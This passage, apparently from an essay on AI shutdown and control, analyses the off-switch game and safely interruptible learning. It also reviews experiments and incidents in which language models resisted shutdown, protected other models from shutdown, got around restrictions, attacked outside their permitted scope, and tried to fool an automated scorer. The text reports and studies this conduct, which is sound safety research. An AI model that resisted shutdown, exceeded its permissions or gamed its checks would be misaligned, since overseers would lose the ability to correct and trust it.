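Here *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how fast her chance of allowing the action rises with its value to her. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on that value. This gain is larger when the robot is less sure what she wants. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

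All of this assumes that the robot is unsure what it should be trying to do. The weather-station planner is unsure only whether the station will last. It can be 87% sure that the station will run for a year and still be certain that running for a year is the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about what the person wants should wait only if she never makes mistakes. The planner has even less reason to wait, because its score doesn't include her interests.

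A demand for reliability can therefore favor keeping the operator in control or excluding her, depending on the outcome required. If the outcome is that the robot does what she would want, acting at once achieves it 70% of the time, while waiting for her decision achieves it 90% of the time, since she errs 10% of the time. An optimizer that maximized only the probability of this outcome would make sure she could still switch it off. If the outcome is that the station runs for a year, the same optimizer has a reason to lock her out.

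Being nearly sure that an action is good doesn't always justify acting alone. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −50. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good expects 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 from acting at once. If it waits for the decision of a human who errs with probability *e*, it expects 0.99 − 1.49*e*, so it should wait if the human errs less than about a third of the time.

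Misplaced confidence is a more serious problem. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of actions that turn out to be good only 70% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 0.98 from acting and 0.89 from waiting, so it acts and averages 0.4, when waiting would have averaged 0.6. Designers could build in extra doubt, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more doubt than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Deferring also isn't always the right policy. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

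The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. If that source were wrong 5% of the time and she were wrong 10% of the time, relying on it would yield 0.65 and waiting for her 0.60. So an optimizer that gets better at predicting people may lose this reason to defer to them, even if it still aims to help them.

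### Training that ignores interruptions

A learning agent can come to avoid its operator without reasoning about off switches. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Ignoring how long each job takes, going outside then earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort.

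Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as though the agent had chosen to shut down, rather than as an event in its environment.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

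Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the next action, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including a forced shutdown. Without discounting, going outside has a value of 1 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa, so only the Q-learning robot still prefers going outside to sorting.

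Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, but it becomes so if its update target uses an action newly sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so they don't apply if an operator interrupts it every time from the start.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four methods in small simulated worlds: Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa (which they call Empirical Sarsa), the repaired version (Virtual Sarsa), and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward. In one world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random.

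A third world has a flawed reward. The agent can work in a simulation or for real. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. If the agent chooses real work, a supervisor first simulates its policy and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort with a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The last column below follows from these rules.

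| Training method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Average reward in the third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw in the reward, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody checked. The evolution strategy avoided exploiting the flaw in the simulation but exploited it in reality, scoring more than the 1.8 it would have got otherwise. Langlois and Everitt think the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

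How a method responds to the supervisor depends on what its training target includes. Earlier researchers had suggested that it depends on whether the method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or a different one, as Q-learning does, but Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still behaves like Q-learning. The targets for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no term for the supervisor's interference. Empirical Sarsa's target includes interference with later actions, but not with the current one. An evolution strategy compares only total rewards, so anything that changes the total, including the supervisor, can shape the policy. Of the four methods, it comes closest to a plain demand for the outcome, and it adapted to the supervisor most fully.

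None of the methods handled both the switch and the whisky correctly, because a method that ignores interference also ignores harmful interference. Designers can avoid this problem by recording the whisky's effect as part of the world, so that Q-learning learns to avoid it. Similarly, whether an operator counts as a disturbance depends partly on how the training data record a shutdown. If they record it as an event in the world, and not as a change to the agent's action, Q-learning can learn to avoid shutdowns as well.

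An agent that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them. If an operator stops it because its goal is wrong, it will pursue the same goal again as soon as the operator lets it resume. It also won't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that shuts down every night at 2 a.m. and ought to leave its work in a sensible state, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

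They also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language-model agents with such methods, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically cover those agents.

### Language models and shutdown orders

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Resistance varied widely between models and depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown. The models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put standing instructions there.

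In a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, a model working through a series of maths problems sees a notice that requesting the next problem will trigger a shutdown. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in this test. It reports that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt said clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, and the same wording also stopped it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

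Unclear instructions don't seem to fully explain the resistance, though. Palisade's own post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes a series of increasingly firm prompts, the last of which put shutdown above every other instruction. These prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't eliminate it. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Small differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement between the two teams.

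In the comments on the DeepMind write-up, one reader objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong name for the cause. The reader argued that a model that resists shutdown so it can finish its task is reasoning as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts, whether or not it has any general wish to survive. A defender of the write-up replied that people can limit a goal in the same prompt that gives it, which makes it much less worrying than a goal the model has in every context. On the narrower question of how an optimizer treats its operator, the objection seems right, because even a goal that comes from the prompt can make the operator an obstacle.

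But the test provides little evidence about the effect of demanding reliability, because it doesn't vary how certain the model has to be of finishing. The model may also not treat the shutdown as real. A member of the DeepMind team noted that Gemini often approached the whole scene as a puzzle.

Other tests suggest different causes. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind study found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once the prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. Businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz told the magazine that their prompts didn't stress goals either. Gemini 3 Flash still protected another model from shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two models' earlier interactions had been positive. Pressure to finish a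 task doesn't obviously explain this result.

A cleaner test would give a model the same task and the same chance of interruption in every run, but tell it in some runs that a person will interrupt if the work is going wrong, and in others that interruptions are random, like power cuts. A model that treats its operator as a source of information should guard against the random interruptions and accept the person's. A model that resisted both equally would be treating the person as another random disturbance.

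### Agents trained for long tasks

A model that works for days has more time to get around an obstacle, and its developers have trained it not to give up easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model in limited internal use. The model sometimes got around restrictions on what it could do, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions, and later restored limited access.

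This looks like the persistence that the argument for control predicts, but the account suggests other causes too. In one case the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and it followed the wrong one. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept this model within bounds for longer. Some of the violations may therefore have happened because the model forgot a rule, not because it was deliberately removing an obstacle.

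Long runs would produce more violations even if a model's inclinations stayed the same. If each attempt at a task carries an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, a model that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. To show that demanding reliable results itself makes violations more likely, researchers would have to compare models that make the same number of attempts under stricter and looser standards of success.

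In the largest incident so far, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their permitted scope and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

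The agents had clear orders to use only one intended method, and they discussed this limit at length, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for what they did. But the intended method could not work on many of the tasks, perhaps 30–40% by the benchmark authors' estimate. On those tasks, an agent could pass only by fooling the scorer, so it had a reason to find out how the scorer worked.

This resembles Cohen and Hutter's agent, which shifts its efforts from the box to the camera. Both agents pursue the measurement of success instead of the success their designers intended. This behavior is weaker evidence that agents treat human operators as disturbances, because when agents in the transcripts considered disguising what they had done, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw concerned only the automated scorer, not people.

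Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to make its own result more certain. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, which may have contributed. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a demand for reliable results was the cause.

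Changing how impossible tasks are scored would be easier than changing an agent's motives. If a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an agent that cares only about its score should try to fool the scorer, however small its chance of success. If an honest report that the task is impossible scored 0.3, and a failed deception still scored 0, deception would be worthwhile only if it worked more than 30% of the time. But an agent might then give up on any task it had less than a 30% chance of solving.
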